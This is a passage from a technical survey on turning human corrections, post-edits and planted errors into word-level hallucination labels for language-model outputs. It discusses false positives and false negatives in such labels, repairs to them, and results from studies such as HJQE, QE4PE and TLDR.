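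Sentence ratings and edit rates were only loosely related for some language pairs. The correlation was −0.21 for English–Chinese, −0.42 for English–German, −0.61 for Estonian–English and −0.76 for Romanian–English, where −1 would mean that the edit rate rises in exact proportion as the rating falls. The two pairs with the weakest correlations are those in HJQE, which also have the highest minimum shares of false positives. However, most German translations had high ratings, and a narrow range of ratings by itself weakens a correlation.

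### What carries over to hallucinations

A BAD tag covers any translation fault, including bad grammar and clumsy wording, while a hallucination label covers only unsupported content. If the HJQE experts had marked only unsupported content, they would have marked fewer words, and even more of the edit-derived tags would have been false positives.

Post-editors, however, aim to produce a good translation, whereas Yu and colleagues asked their annotators to correct only the hallucinated segments, which should prevent most synonym swaps and stylistic edits. Language models also tend to write fluent English, so a human corrector has less to tidy up than in the MLQE-PE translations. A model that rewrites the whole response may change sound words as often as the post-editors did, or more often.

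So the causes carry over, but the percentages do not. The arithmetic behind them does, because it applies to any error that affects a small share of words. Let $h$ be the share of words that are hallucinated, $r$ the share of those that the comparison marks, and $e$ the share of supported words that it marks by mistake. Precision is then

$$
P = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + (1-h)\,e}
$$

If 10% of the words are hallucinated and the comparison marks all of them, precision is 69% when it also marks 5% of the supported words and 36% when it marks 20% of them. There are nine supported words for every hallucinated one, so even occasional rewording makes a large share of the marked words false positives.

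Researchers could measure $e$ for corrected hallucinations by copying HJQE's design. Annotators would mark the responses without seeing the corrections, and the researchers would compare their marks with the edit-derived labels.

### Repairs and the faults they address

Each repair works on some causes of false positives and leaves others alone:

| Fault | Repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and reordering | Tag refinement: clear a mark if the accepted wording leaves the sentence about as probable | A false number can be as probable as the true one |
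| Errors broken into fragments | Tree-based annotation: mark whole grammatical phrases | Needs a correct parse and alignment |
| Variant spellings, word endings and missed matches | String similarity: clear a mark if the words look alike | Synonyms often look different |
| Knock-on changes to verbs and pronouns | Mark only names, numbers and content words | Misses wrong prepositions and a false "not" |
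| Any change that keeps the meaning | Have an entailment or language model check each changed span | The model makes mistakes of its own |

### Replacing phrases and measuring probability

Yang and colleagues designed tag refinement and tree-based annotation for HJQE. Tag refinement replaces each BAD span with the matching phrase from the better text. A small language model then calculates the sentence's perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. If the replacement changes the perplexity by less than 1, the program changes the tag to OK.

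In the example that illustrates the method, a sentence about being happy to speak, the program clears four of the five false positives. The words for "I", "so" and "happy" are the same in both texts, so the change in perplexity is 0. Replacing the word for "speak" changes the perplexity by 0.47. Replacing "asked" with "invited" changes it by 10.89, and "asked" stays BAD although the experts accepted it.

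Tree-based annotation starts from grammatical phrases instead of the edit-derived tags. A parser finds the phrases in the translation, and the program replaces each one with its counterpart from the better text. It then divides the change in perplexity by the number of words in the phrase and marks the non-overlapping phrases with the largest falls per word. In the sentence about the hook, replacing the five-word phrase meaning "being bumped on it" lowers the perplexity by 101, or 20 per word. Replacing the same phrase without its passive marker gives the same total fall over four words, or 25 per word, so the program ranks the shorter phrase higher.

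To measure the benefit, Yang and colleagues trained models on automatic tags, trained them further on the expert tags, and then tested them against expert tags:

| Automatic tags used before the expert tags | English–German, Matthews correlation | English–Chinese, Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.386 |
| Edit-derived tags without repair | 0.248 | 0.391 |
| Edit-derived tags after tag refinement | 0.275 | 0.404 |
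| Tree-based annotation | 0.277 | 0.413 |

Without repair, the automatic tags lowered the score for German and barely raised it for Chinese. The repairs made the tags useful, but the gains are small. When training included no expert tags, tree-based annotation raised the correlation for Chinese from 0.152 to 0.215 but lowered it for German from 0.095 to 0.089.

The automatic tags in this experiment came from pairs of independently produced machine and human translations, which contain much more incidental rewording than corrections do, so the gains on real corrections might be smaller.

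Translators also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the tags that two models predicted for 100 sentences per language. In the 2022 version, the model trained on repaired and expert tags averaged 3.47 for German and 3.81 for Chinese, compared with 2.86 and 2.96 for the model trained on edit-derived tags. Only the first model was trained on expert tags, so the ratings do not show how much the repair contributed.

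Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining mistakes to badly matched sentence pairs, errors in the phrase alignment, and perplexity scores that conflict with human judgement. The last is the most serious for hallucinations, because a rule based on perplexity finds clumsy text and a typical hallucination reads well. For example, "two parked cars" and "three parked cars" are about equally probable in English, so tag refinement would probably mark a wrong number as correct.

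### Comparing the letters of two words

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (October 2026) apply a simpler filter in *Fact over Fiction*, a study of Sinhala-to-English translation. They corrupt correct English translations, for example by swapping names, changing numbers or having a translation model reword the sentence at random. They then use SequenceMatcher to compare the corrupted text with the correct one. Replacement and added words in the corrupted text get the label 1, and missing words get no label.

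The random rewordings contain many harmless variants. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke first discard rewordings whose meaning is too close to the original by an automatic similarity score, which removes 64% of them. In the remaining ones, they compare each marked word with the words in the matching part of the correct text and up to three words on either side. The similarity of two words $a$ and $b$ is

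$$
\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}
$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of letters in the words, and $M$ is the number of letters that SequenceMatcher matches between them. If the similarity is at least 0.80, the program changes the label to 0. "Colour" and "color" share five letters out of six and five, which gives 10/11, or 0.91.

At this threshold, the filter cleared 13.3% of the 32,889 marked words in the rewordings that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke analysed. More than half of the cleared words were identical, apart from capitals, to a nearby word in the correct text. The comparison had missed these matches because of reordering or alignment, so much of the filter's benefit came from restoring them rather than from recognising variants.

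To check the filter, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke inspected 20 cleared words in each range of similarity. True variants made up all 20 words between 0.90 and 1, 11 of those between 0.80 and 0.90, and only 3 of those between 0.70 and 0.80. The rest were different words, such as "their" and "the". The samples are small, but they suggest that any threshold below 0.80 would clear mostly the wrong words.

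The filter can't recognise synonyms that look different. "Stated" and "said" have a similarity of 0.60, so "stated" keeps its mark. In the bicycle example it does no better:

| Rejected | Accepted | Similarity | Is the rejected word hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 0.75 | Yes |
| jacket | coat | 0.40 | No |
| two | three | 0.25 | Yes |

At 0.80 the program clears none of these words, so the true word "jacket" stays marked. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would clear the false word "man" and still leave "jacket" marked. Any threshold low enough to clear "jacket" would also clear "man", because the similarity depends on spelling and "man" is spelled like "woman". Even 0.80 is too low for some opposites. "Legal" and "illegal" have a similarity of 0.83, so if a response wrongly called something legal, the program would clear the error.

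Obeysekara and Jayatilleke don't apply the filter to texts in which a program only swapped a name, a number or another chosen word, because those changes are errors by construction. They also describe a problem that comparing spellings can't solve. Colloquial Sinhala often omits the subject of a sentence, but English requires one, so a translation system has to add it. If the correct text has no matching word, the comparison labels the added subject as a hallucination, and a detector trained on these labels can flag valid subjects.

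### Marking only the words that carry facts

A developer could also ignore changes to small grammatical words and mark only names, numbers and content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). In "A man is walking his dog", this would remove the marks on "is" and "his" but keep the one on "man". It would not help with "jacket", which is a noun.

A stricter version marks only names and numbers, because changing them rarely preserves the meaning. On the bicycle pair it would mark only "two", giving perfect precision but recall of one in three. The detector that Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained matched the labels better for swapped names and changed numbers (F1 of 0.92 and 0.93) than for random rewordings (0.83). They attribute the difference to paraphrases in the rewordings.

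How many hallucinations the strict version misses depends on what kinds of errors the responses contain. In the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected, wrong positions were even more common than wrong numbers, and a wrong position may be a single preposition, such as "under" instead of "on". Ignoring small words would miss those errors, as well as a false "not". The strict version therefore suits a developer who wants a small, clean set of labels and doesn't need labels for most kinds of hallucination.

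### Checking each change by meaning

An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To check a changed span, a program can put the rejected wording back into the accepted response and use the model to compare the result with the original. If the accepted response is "a woman in a red coat", then "a man in a red coat" contradicts it, so "man" stays marked. "A woman in a red jacket" is compatible with it, so the program can remove the mark from "jacket".

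This test compares the two responses with each other, not with the facts, so it still marks a true word as hallucinated if the corrector replaced it with a false one. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has the same limitation by design. It counts only the claims in the flawed text that are missing from the reference, which excludes differences in wording but treats the reference as true. Giving the model the source would solve this. In the bicycle example, the image shows a red jacket, so a model that describes it correctly would not mark the word, whatever the corrector wrote.

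People can also check the changed spans. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports that the creators of the HaDeS dataset used a language model to alter passages of web text, then asked annotators whether each altered span was a hallucination given the original. For corrections like those of Yu and colleagues, an annotator would judge two or three changed segments per response, which is much less work than searching the whole response for errors.

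*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a critic model instead of the comparison to identify the hallucinated fragments in a response. A program then restores the original wording wherever the critic has paraphrased it and finds the fragments in the text. This way, synonyms and reordering cause no false positives. The critic examines each response several times to reduce random variation, but repetition does not correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

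### How well models separate meaning from wording

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) tested this skill directly in *SwissGov-RSD*. They collected 224 pages from Swiss government websites, each in English, German, French and Italian. The versions should have the same content but sometimes differ because of translation errors or missed updates. Annotators compared the English text with each of the others and scored differences in meaning from 1 (a minor detail) to 5 (completely different), leaving everything else at 0. They marked differences in 10% to 17% of the words.

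The models then scored each word. The table shows the rank correlation between their scores and the annotators', multiplied by 100. For comparison, it includes results on an artificial benchmark that Vamvas and Sennrich built from annotated sentence pairs, partly by joining, shuffling and machine-translating sentences.

| | Artificial benchmark (German, French, Italian) | Government pages (German, French, Italian) |
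|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | 43.0, 40.5, 42.5 | 4.2, 1.2, 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini after training on the task | 81.6, 79.9, 78.2 | 3.9, 1.1, 5.3 |
| Word vectors from LaBSE, no training on the task | 40.6, 42.3, 45.3 | 20.6, 8.2, 25.6 |
| Agreement between two annotators | – | 56.1, 43.6, 65.1 |

GPT-4o-mini did best on the artificial benchmark, but its scores for the real pages were almost unrelated to the annotators' scores. Wastl and colleagues suggest that it had learned the patterns of the artificial data. The language models also missed differences, particularly towards the end of a document, and some outputs had the wrong number of scores.

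These results probably underestimate how well a model could check corrections. The test pages average around 400 words and their two versions are in different languages, while a labelling program compares two short texts in one language and can check one change at a time. The language models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Still, the drop in performance from artificial to real text is a reason to test any checker on real corrections before trusting it to remove marks.

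The most robust method on the real pages was the simplest. A multilingual model turns every word into a vector that depends on its context, and the difference score for a word $a_i$ is

$$
\text{diff}(a_i) = 1 - \max_j \cos\big(h(a_i),\, h(b_j)\big)
$$

where $h(a_i)$ is the word's vector, $h(b_j)$ is the vector of the $j$-th word in the other text, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A word gets a low score if the other text contains a close match anywhere, so reordering does little harm, and "jacket" should match "coat" despite the spelling. But words that appear in similar contexts also tend to have similar vectors, and "two" and "three" are such words. A threshold loose enough to clear "jacket" might clear the false number as well, so numbers and names would still need an exact comparison.

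## False negatives: hallucinations left unmarked

A comparison marks only words that changed, so it misses a hallucination whenever the accepted response keeps the false words. There are other causes too:

| Cause | Rejected response | Accepted response | Facts | False words left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrector overlooks an error | The ferry leaves pier four at nine. | The ferry leaves pier four at ten. | Pier two, at ten | four |
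| Two separately written responses share an error | The novel follows a doctor in Rome. | It tells the story of a nurse in Rome. | A nurse in Milan | Rome |
| One falsehood replaces another | The tower has six floors. | The tower has eight floors. | Seven floors | eight (in the accepted response) |
| The correction is an insertion | Children can take the drug. | Children over twelve can take the drug. | Only over twelve | Children |
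| The corrector changes only the first mention | Anna is a vet. As a vet, she works nights. | Anna is a nurse. As a vet, she works nights. | A nurse | the second "vet" |
| An omission misleads | The drug relieved pain. | The drug relieved pain but caused two strokes. | Both effects occurred | none |

The two texts contain no clue that the pier or the city is wrong. The mistake about Anna's job is easier to find because a program that has marked a replaced word can search for the same word elsewhere in the response. It should send any matches to a person for review instead of marking them, since another sentence may correctly call Anna's sister a vet.

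Gap tags could record the missing age limit for the drug, but the omitted strokes are a different case. That rejected response misleads the reader by leaving them out, but every word in it is true, so an annotator looking for unsupported words would mark nothing either.

### Errors that professional editors missed

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, measured how many known errors professional translators leave in a text. They planted 13 serious errors in machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, from English into Italian and Dutch. The study involved 42 translators, of whom 24 corrected these texts. Some of them saw highlights on words that might be wrong:

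| Highlights shown | Basis for the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44% |
| Consensus | At least two of three earlier translators had changed the word | Just over 60% | 63% |
| Unsupervised | The translation model was uncertain about the word | 100% | 60% |
| Supervised | A model trained on human error annotations flagged the word | Just over 60% | 60% |

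Without highlights, the translators missed more than half of the errors. Highlights helped, but translators still left 40% of the errors in place even when the highlights covered every error.

The errors also differed greatly in how often translators caught them. Without highlights, all six translators (three per language) dealt with an invented addition, but only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers, and all six missed the same three of the four wrong acronyms. In another case, the English text reported no significant differences and the planted error removed the negation. Half of the translators without highlights corrected this, and none of the highlights raised that share. The natural correction is to insert the negation again, so a comparison could leave the error unmarked even when a translator had caught it.

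Thirteen errors and six translators per condition make a small sample, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. However, other translators also counted the errors in a sample of the texts before and after correction. Unaided correction reduced major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. These are net figures, since a translator can also introduce errors.

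Highlights also changed where people edited. To separate this effect from the quality of the highlights, Sarti and colleagues compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had not seen any. In the Dutch social media posts, translators with highlights changed 7–11% of the characters outside the highlighted passages, while those without highlights changed 15–17% of the same text. Italian translators with highlights, however, made more than twice as many edits overall, including more outside the highlights. Each condition had only three translators per language, so individual habits may explain part of this.

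The Dutch pattern suggests a risk in giving correctors a list of suspected faults, as Xiao and colleagues did with their rewriting model. People who work from such a list may pay less attention to everything else, so their leaving an unlisted word unchanged is weaker evidence that the word is right.

### Correcting compared with marking

*Correct Me If You Can* looks more closely at what correctors miss. Ten people, most of them translation students, worked on German machine translations of TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

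One speaker mentioned the software "cadnano", which the translation system turned into "Caboano". The editor left the wrong name, although the right one was in the English sentence. The paper calls this a "telephone game" effect, after the game in which players pass on a misheard message. Editors dealing with more obvious faults miss mistakes that read well, as hallucinations usually do.

In another sentence, a speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The system took "today" to mean when the speaker looks. The editor replaced the system's word with the German for "daily", which kept the misreading. A comparison would rightly mark the system's word, but the corrected sentence would still be wrong. The paper uses these examples as illustrations and does not count how often the problem occurs.

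Participants changed more than twice as many words when correcting sentences as they marked when marking errors. They left 26% of the sentences unmarked but only 0.3% uncorrected. Part of the difference comes from over-editing and part from missing words, which participants could not mark. For example, the system had dropped "ordinarily" from one sentence and a preposition from another. Some participants asked for a way to mark these omissions.

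A correction records the missing word only in the accepted response, so labels on the rejected response lose this advantage of correcting over marking. Correcting a sentence also took about five times as long as marking it, so several people could mark a sentence independently in the same total time that one person needs to correct it.

People who mark errors directly also miss many of them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual review of error spans marked by language models and by crowdworkers. The model-marked spans that reviewers judged correct had a character overlap of only 24% with the crowdworkers' spans on a strict measure, and 51% on a looser one. This suggests that the crowdworkers missed many real errors. The reviewers fully accepted only 45% of a sample of 108 human annotations, so the crowdworkers were not simply being cautious.

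### Whether preferences register false statements

A corrector at least looks for errors, while someone who only has to pick the better of two responses may never do so.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how far people's overall judgements depend on accuracy. Crowdworkers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten types of error. A regression then estimated how much each type lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

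The raters may have noticed the false statements and not cared, or they may not have noticed them. A second experiment suggests that many went unnoticed. Hosking and colleagues gave language models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then checked the responses for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves:

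| Style of the response | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers judged assertive responses factually wrong at about eleven times the crowdworkers' rate. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked at most about 60 responses per style and knew what they were testing. The gap is still too large to ignore, especially since these crowdworkers were explicitly told to check facts.

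Assertive responses also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the ratings, or good responses may simply sound more confident. If a judge prefers a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, labelling by comparison will mark words in the true answer as hallucinated and leave the false answer unmarked.

Later studies of citations suggest that the outcome depends on who is judging. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from the general public on answers that cite web pages. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Responses with more supporting citations won more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.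 Voters appear to have rewarded citations without checking them, although the analysis shows only a correlation.

Experts did better in *SciArena* (2025), where 102 researchers with an hour's training compared answers to scientific questions. Supporting citations again helped a response (0.155), but irrelevant or contradicting ones counted against it (−0.154). This limits the pessimistic conclusion, since people who know the subject seem to notice at least some unsupported claims. However, the study grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so it doesn't show how experts reacted to contradictions alone.

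*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these expert comparisons. It found that a response with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, after controlling for length, content and the variety of sources. *SciArena*'s own analysis had found a slight preference for more citations. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised responses whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty is weak evidence that judges check claims.

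The instructions given to judges also affect how closely their ratings reflect errors. Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers look for specific errors before giving an overall rating. These workers' ratings were more strongly related to almost every type of error than the ratings of those who gave only a rating. Anyone collecting preferences to use as hallucination labels should therefore ask judges to check for errors before choosing, and ideally record which errors they find.

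### How much an unmarked word proves

Take an invented response of 100 words, 10 of them hallucinated. The corrector notices seven and replaces or deletes six of them. The seventh is "wearing" in "The man is wearing a helmet", which the corrector fixes by inserting "not". The corrector has found 70% of the hallucinated words, but the comparison marks only six:

$$
R_{\text{corrector}} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70, \qquad R_{\text{labels}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60
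$$

Suppose the comparison also marks six supported words, which gives the same counts as the earlier scoring example:

| | Hallucinated | Supported | Odds that a word is hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 10 | 90 | 1 to 9 |
| Marked words | 6 | 6 | 1 to 1 |
| Unmarked words | 4 | 84 | 1 to 21 |

A mark multiplies the odds of hallucination by 9, while the absence of a mark only divides them by about 2.3, so an unmarked word is weaker evidence than a marked one. A corrector normally has some reason to change a word, but may leave a word alone after checking it, after glancing at it or without reading it.

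An unmarked word is still more likely than a marked one to have the right label. Of the 88 unmarked words, 84 are supported, whereas only half of the marked words are hallucinated. But 90% of all the words are supported, so the comparison accounts for little of this accuracy on unmarked words.

Marks are not always the stronger evidence. Let $m$ be the share of hallucinated words that the comparison misses and $e$ the share of supported words that it marks by mistake. As long as both are below one half, a mark shifts the odds more than its absence does if

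$$
m > e
$$

Here $m$ is 40% and $e$ is 6.7%. Careful corrections made in place probably meet this condition, because they change few supported words. The Chinese translations that Yang and colleagues studied probably don't. The comparison marked so many correct words there that an unmarked word was probably correct, but a mark was only weak evidence of an error.

### Treating unchanged words as unlabelled

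If correctors miss many errors, a developer can treat the marked words as hallucinated and the unchanged ones as unlabelled. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods that treats the unlabelled words as a mixture of supported words and missed hallucinations. Leaving the unchanged words out of training would not work, because a detector trained only on hallucinated words could get a perfect training score by marking everything.

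In one simple version, the detector learns to predict which words will be marked. Suppose that the comparison never marks a supported word, and that it marks each hallucinated word with the same probability $c$. Then

$$
P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{P(\text{marked})}{c}
$$

If $c$ is 0.6, a word with a 30% chance of being marked has a 50% chance of being hallucinated.

Both assumptions are doubtful. False positives are common, and the chance of a mark depends heavily on the type of error. The unaided translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues caught the invented addition every time but hardly ever caught a wrong acronym. If correctors never catch a certain type of error, the detector learns that its chance of being marked is close to zero, and dividing by 0.6 barely changes that. The formula can therefore make up only for random misses. A cruder alternative, keeping the label 0 for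 unchanged words but giving them less weight in training, has the same limitation.

Using several correctors reduces the number of misses. If each one independently catches 70% of the hallucinated words, two together catch 91% and three catch 97%. In practice the gain is smaller, because different people tend to miss the same errors. The six unaided translators all missed the same three of the 13 planted errors. If each had caught a random 44% of the errors, all six would have missed only about 3% of them, or less than one error.

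More correctors also make more unnecessary changes. If each of three correctors independently changes 5% of the supported words, together they change 14%. One way to limit the damage is to use their disagreements:

- If at least two of the three change a word, mark it as hallucinated.
- If only one changes it, leave it unlabelled.
- If nobody changes it, treat it as supported, or as unlabelled if the errors are hard to spot.

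The correctors should work without seeing each other's edits, because those edits could steer their attention just as highlights do.

Another remedy is to check the accepted response separately against the source. If the checker finds a false word there, and the alignment matches it with the same word in the rejected response, the program can mark both. In the examples at the start of this section, this check would catch the wrong pier, the wrong city and the second "vet". It would also reveal that the tower doesn't have eight floors. It would not help with the drug for children, because that accepted response is correct. The checker also needs evidence that the corrector did not have.

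A developer can estimate how many errors correctors miss by planting a few known errors among the responses, as Sarti and colleagues did in their test. The share of these planted errors that correctors change estimates $c$. Separate estimates for names, numbers and negations would show where an unchanged word is least trustworthy.

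## Training hallucination detectors on the labels

Word labels are useful mainly because a detector can learn from them and then mark new responses that nobody has corrected. Most detectors start from an existing language model, and training adds one small part:

1. The developer feeds the source and the response into the model together.
2. The model turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding text.
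3. A classifier turns each vector into a probability that the token is hallucinated.

The simplest classifier is a weighted sum passed through the logistic function:

$$
p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)
$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. CH-Wang and colleagues train a small classifier of this kind without changing the language model. Training most of the other detectors below also adjusts the language model, so that its vectors become more useful for the task.

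Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, here with a mask and a weight:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_i\big[a\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]
$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 for a supported one. With $a = 1$, a predicted hallucination probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss if the token is hallucinated and 0.1 if it is supported.

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the training loss and 0 for the rest. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke mask the Sinhala source, since only the English translation has labels. A developer could also mask words with doubtful labels, such as words that only one of three correctors changed.

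The weight $a$ deals with the rarity of hallucinated words. If 10% of the words are hallucinated, a detector that has learned nothing else gives every word a probability of 0.1, and at a threshold of 0.5 it marks nothing. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, set $a$ to 2 in one experiment. If the true probability for a token is $q$, the loss is then lowest when

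$$
\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\frac{q}{1-q}
$$

With $a = 2$, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of one third. For a well-fitted detector, doubling the weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from a half to a third. But doubling the weight also doubles the influence of every false positive in the labels, so it is a poor choice if many of the marked words are correct.

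### Scoring words and scoring spans

If an annotator marks "a big black dog" and the detector marks only "black dog", word-level precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx, 2024) scores whole spans instead, and counts two spans as a match if their intersection over union is at least 0.5. For "black dog" it is exactly 0.5, so the detector gets full credit. If the detector marked only "dog", it would be 0.25, and the partial match would count as one false positive and one false negative.

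This rule penalizes edit-derived labels because they break errors into fragments. In the earlier example, an annotator would mark the date "May of 1998" as one error, while the comparison marked "May" and "1998" separately. Each fragment covers only a third of the annotator's span, so neither matches. A detector trained on such labels learns to produce fragments, and joining marks across a one-word gap may raise its span score considerably.

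Whitehead and colleagues also treat every run of supported words as a span and average the F1 scores of the two classes. A stray mark in the middle of a long supported run can split it into pieces that no longer match. These rules partly explain why their scores look low. One of their detectors, based on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, reached a span F1 of 30%. When they gave it the annotators' spans and it only had to classify each one as hallucinated or not, it reached 82%. The second score also gives more weight to the more common class, but most of the difficulty is in finding the boundaries.

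### Planting errors instead of correcting them

Corrections are scarce, so many detectors learn from errors planted in good text. As with corrections, the labels come from the differences between the flawed and good versions.

Planting errors in a text makes some of the premises behind the labels easier to satisfy. If the original text is right, every unchanged word is also right, provided that the changes around it have not altered its meaning. If the program that planted the errors recorded their positions, the two versions do not need to be aligned. The premise that every change marks an error can still fail, because the program may produce a harmless paraphrase instead.

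Planted errors have the drawback of being less realistic than the mistakes in corrected responses, which a model actually made. They follow the patterns of the program that inserted them.

### Filling gaps without seeing the source

Zhou and colleagues planted errors in translations and in one-sentence summaries of news articles. They removed words at random and had BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, fill the gaps. BART had no access to the source, so its replacements were guesses.

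Suppose the correct translation is "The museum opens at ten" and the program removes "opens". BART might write "The museum closes at ten". The program then aligns the new sentence with the original by edit distance and gives "closes" the label 1. If BART restores "opens", the program correctly marks nothing. But if BART writes "The museum begins its day at ten", the program marks "begins", "its" and "day", although the sentence is still true.

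The program hid a random share of the words in each sentence, up to 60% for translations and 40% for summaries. It also replaced some words with random ones. As a result, the detector trained on both lightly and heavily damaged sentences.

During training, the detector received the source, the correct text and the corrupted text. It could have learned to compare the two texts and ignore the source, which would fail on new output, where there is no correct version. To discourage this, Zhou and colleagues randomly dropped 30% of the correct text's tokens for translations and 50% for summaries. At test time, the detector saw only the source and the output. Leaving the correct text out of training altogether made little difference for translations but gave a poor detector for summaries.

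For translations, Zhou and colleagues planted the errors in a translation model's output instead of in the human reference, which raised F1 from 63.7% to 65.8% on one test set. But for summaries, using a model's output as the starting text lowered F1 from 61.7% to 38.2%. They point out that summarisation models often hallucinate, so some of the starting text already contained errors, which the program labelled as supported.

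To test the detectors on natural errors, three bilingual annotators marked hallucinated words in two systems' translations of 250 Chinese sentences from patents and COVID-19 texts. For summarisation, Zhou and colleagues used existing annotations of four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles. A word counted as hallucinated if most annotators had marked it.

| Test texts | Hallucinated tokens | Detector, F1 | Best simple rule, F1 | Marking every token, F1 |
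|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations by a standard Transformer | 18.1% | 65.8% | 29.5% | 31% |
| Translations by mBART | 11.1% | 41.9% | 9.9% | 20% |
| Summaries by PtGen | 46.1% | 63.7% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Summaries by TConvS2S | 52.9% | 65.9% | 63.7% | 69% |
| Summaries by a Transformer | 46.7% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 64% |
| Summaries by BERTS2S | 37.5% | 55.5% | 55.1% | 55% |

The simple rules mark a word if it has no counterpart in the source, according to a word-alignment program, a synonym dictionary or a plain search for the same word. The last column was calculated from the share of hallucinated tokens rather than taken from the study, since marking every token as hallucinated gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share.

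On translations, the detector is far better than any of these alternatives. On summaries, it scores about the same as marking every token, and for two of the four systems it scores lower. The published precision and recall imply a Matthews correlation of about 0.58 for the Transformer's translations but only 0.23–0.26 for the summaries. The summary detector is therefore better than chance, but by much less than one would expect from an F1 above 60%. One handicap was its 512-token input limit, which cut an average of 158 tokens from each article, along with any evidence they contained.

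Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance cannot guarantee correct labels, but they argue that the labels are good enough because the detectors trained on them work. That argument is convincing for translations, although detector performance is only an indirect test of the labels. The weak results for summaries could be due to the labels, the missing text or both.

They also trained the same kind of model on tags from real post-edits, using 13,442 English–German sentences. Its F1 on BAD words was 50.8%, against 37.1% for a model trained on errors planted in the corrected sentences and some additional text. The test tags also came from post-edits, which gave the first model an advantage because it had learned the editing habits it was tested on. Planted errors are therefore a poor substitute for real post-edits when predicting what an editor will change, but this comparison does not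 settle which labels are better for finding hallucinations.

### Eight kinds of error in image descriptions

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, planted errors in image descriptions more deliberately. They had Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that could not see the images, change each description in one of eight ways:

| Type | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relationship | A is to the left of B | A is to the right of B |
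| Visual attribute | A is yellow | A is blue |
| Attribute binding | a blue cup beside a yellow plate | a yellow cup beside a blue plate |
| Object identification | a dog chasing a ball | a cat chasing a ball |
| Counting | one duck | four ducks |
| Small object | a wispy cloud in the sky | a clear sky |
| Text in the image | a shirt that reads "heavy fog" | a shirt that reads "happy frog" |
| Counterfactual | a soldier | a soldier with no sword in hand |

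The instructions were to make as few edits as possible. The language model then used a separate prompt to check that each change was of the intended type and not a paraphrase, and the program discarded changes that failed. The process started from more than 120,000 image–description pairs. People had written some of the descriptions, and the language model had assembled most from human answers to questions about the images.

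A token's label depended on whether the same token appeared near the same place in the original. This tolerates small shifts in position, but it might miss a swap. In the attribute-binding example, both colours appear in the original within a few words of their new positions, so a wide enough search would treat both as unchanged. The counterfactual type has a different weakness. The claim that a soldier has no sword is false only if he has one, and a model that cannot see the image has only the details in the description.

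Fu and colleagues trained detectors on two vision-language models and tested them on planted errors in new descriptions. For comparison, they trained a reward model of each kind on the same data with one label per response, and also gave the task to GPT-4o in a prompt:

| Model | Correct on tokens | Correct on sentences | Correct on responses | Average precision on bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
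| Detector based on PaliGemma-3B | 98.6% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 41.3% |
| PaliGemma-3B with one label per response | – | – | 81.1% | – |
| Detector based on Llama-3.2-11B | 98.9% | 90.8% | 88.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B with one label per response | – | – | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 95.5% | 66.9% | 52.9% | 19.7% |

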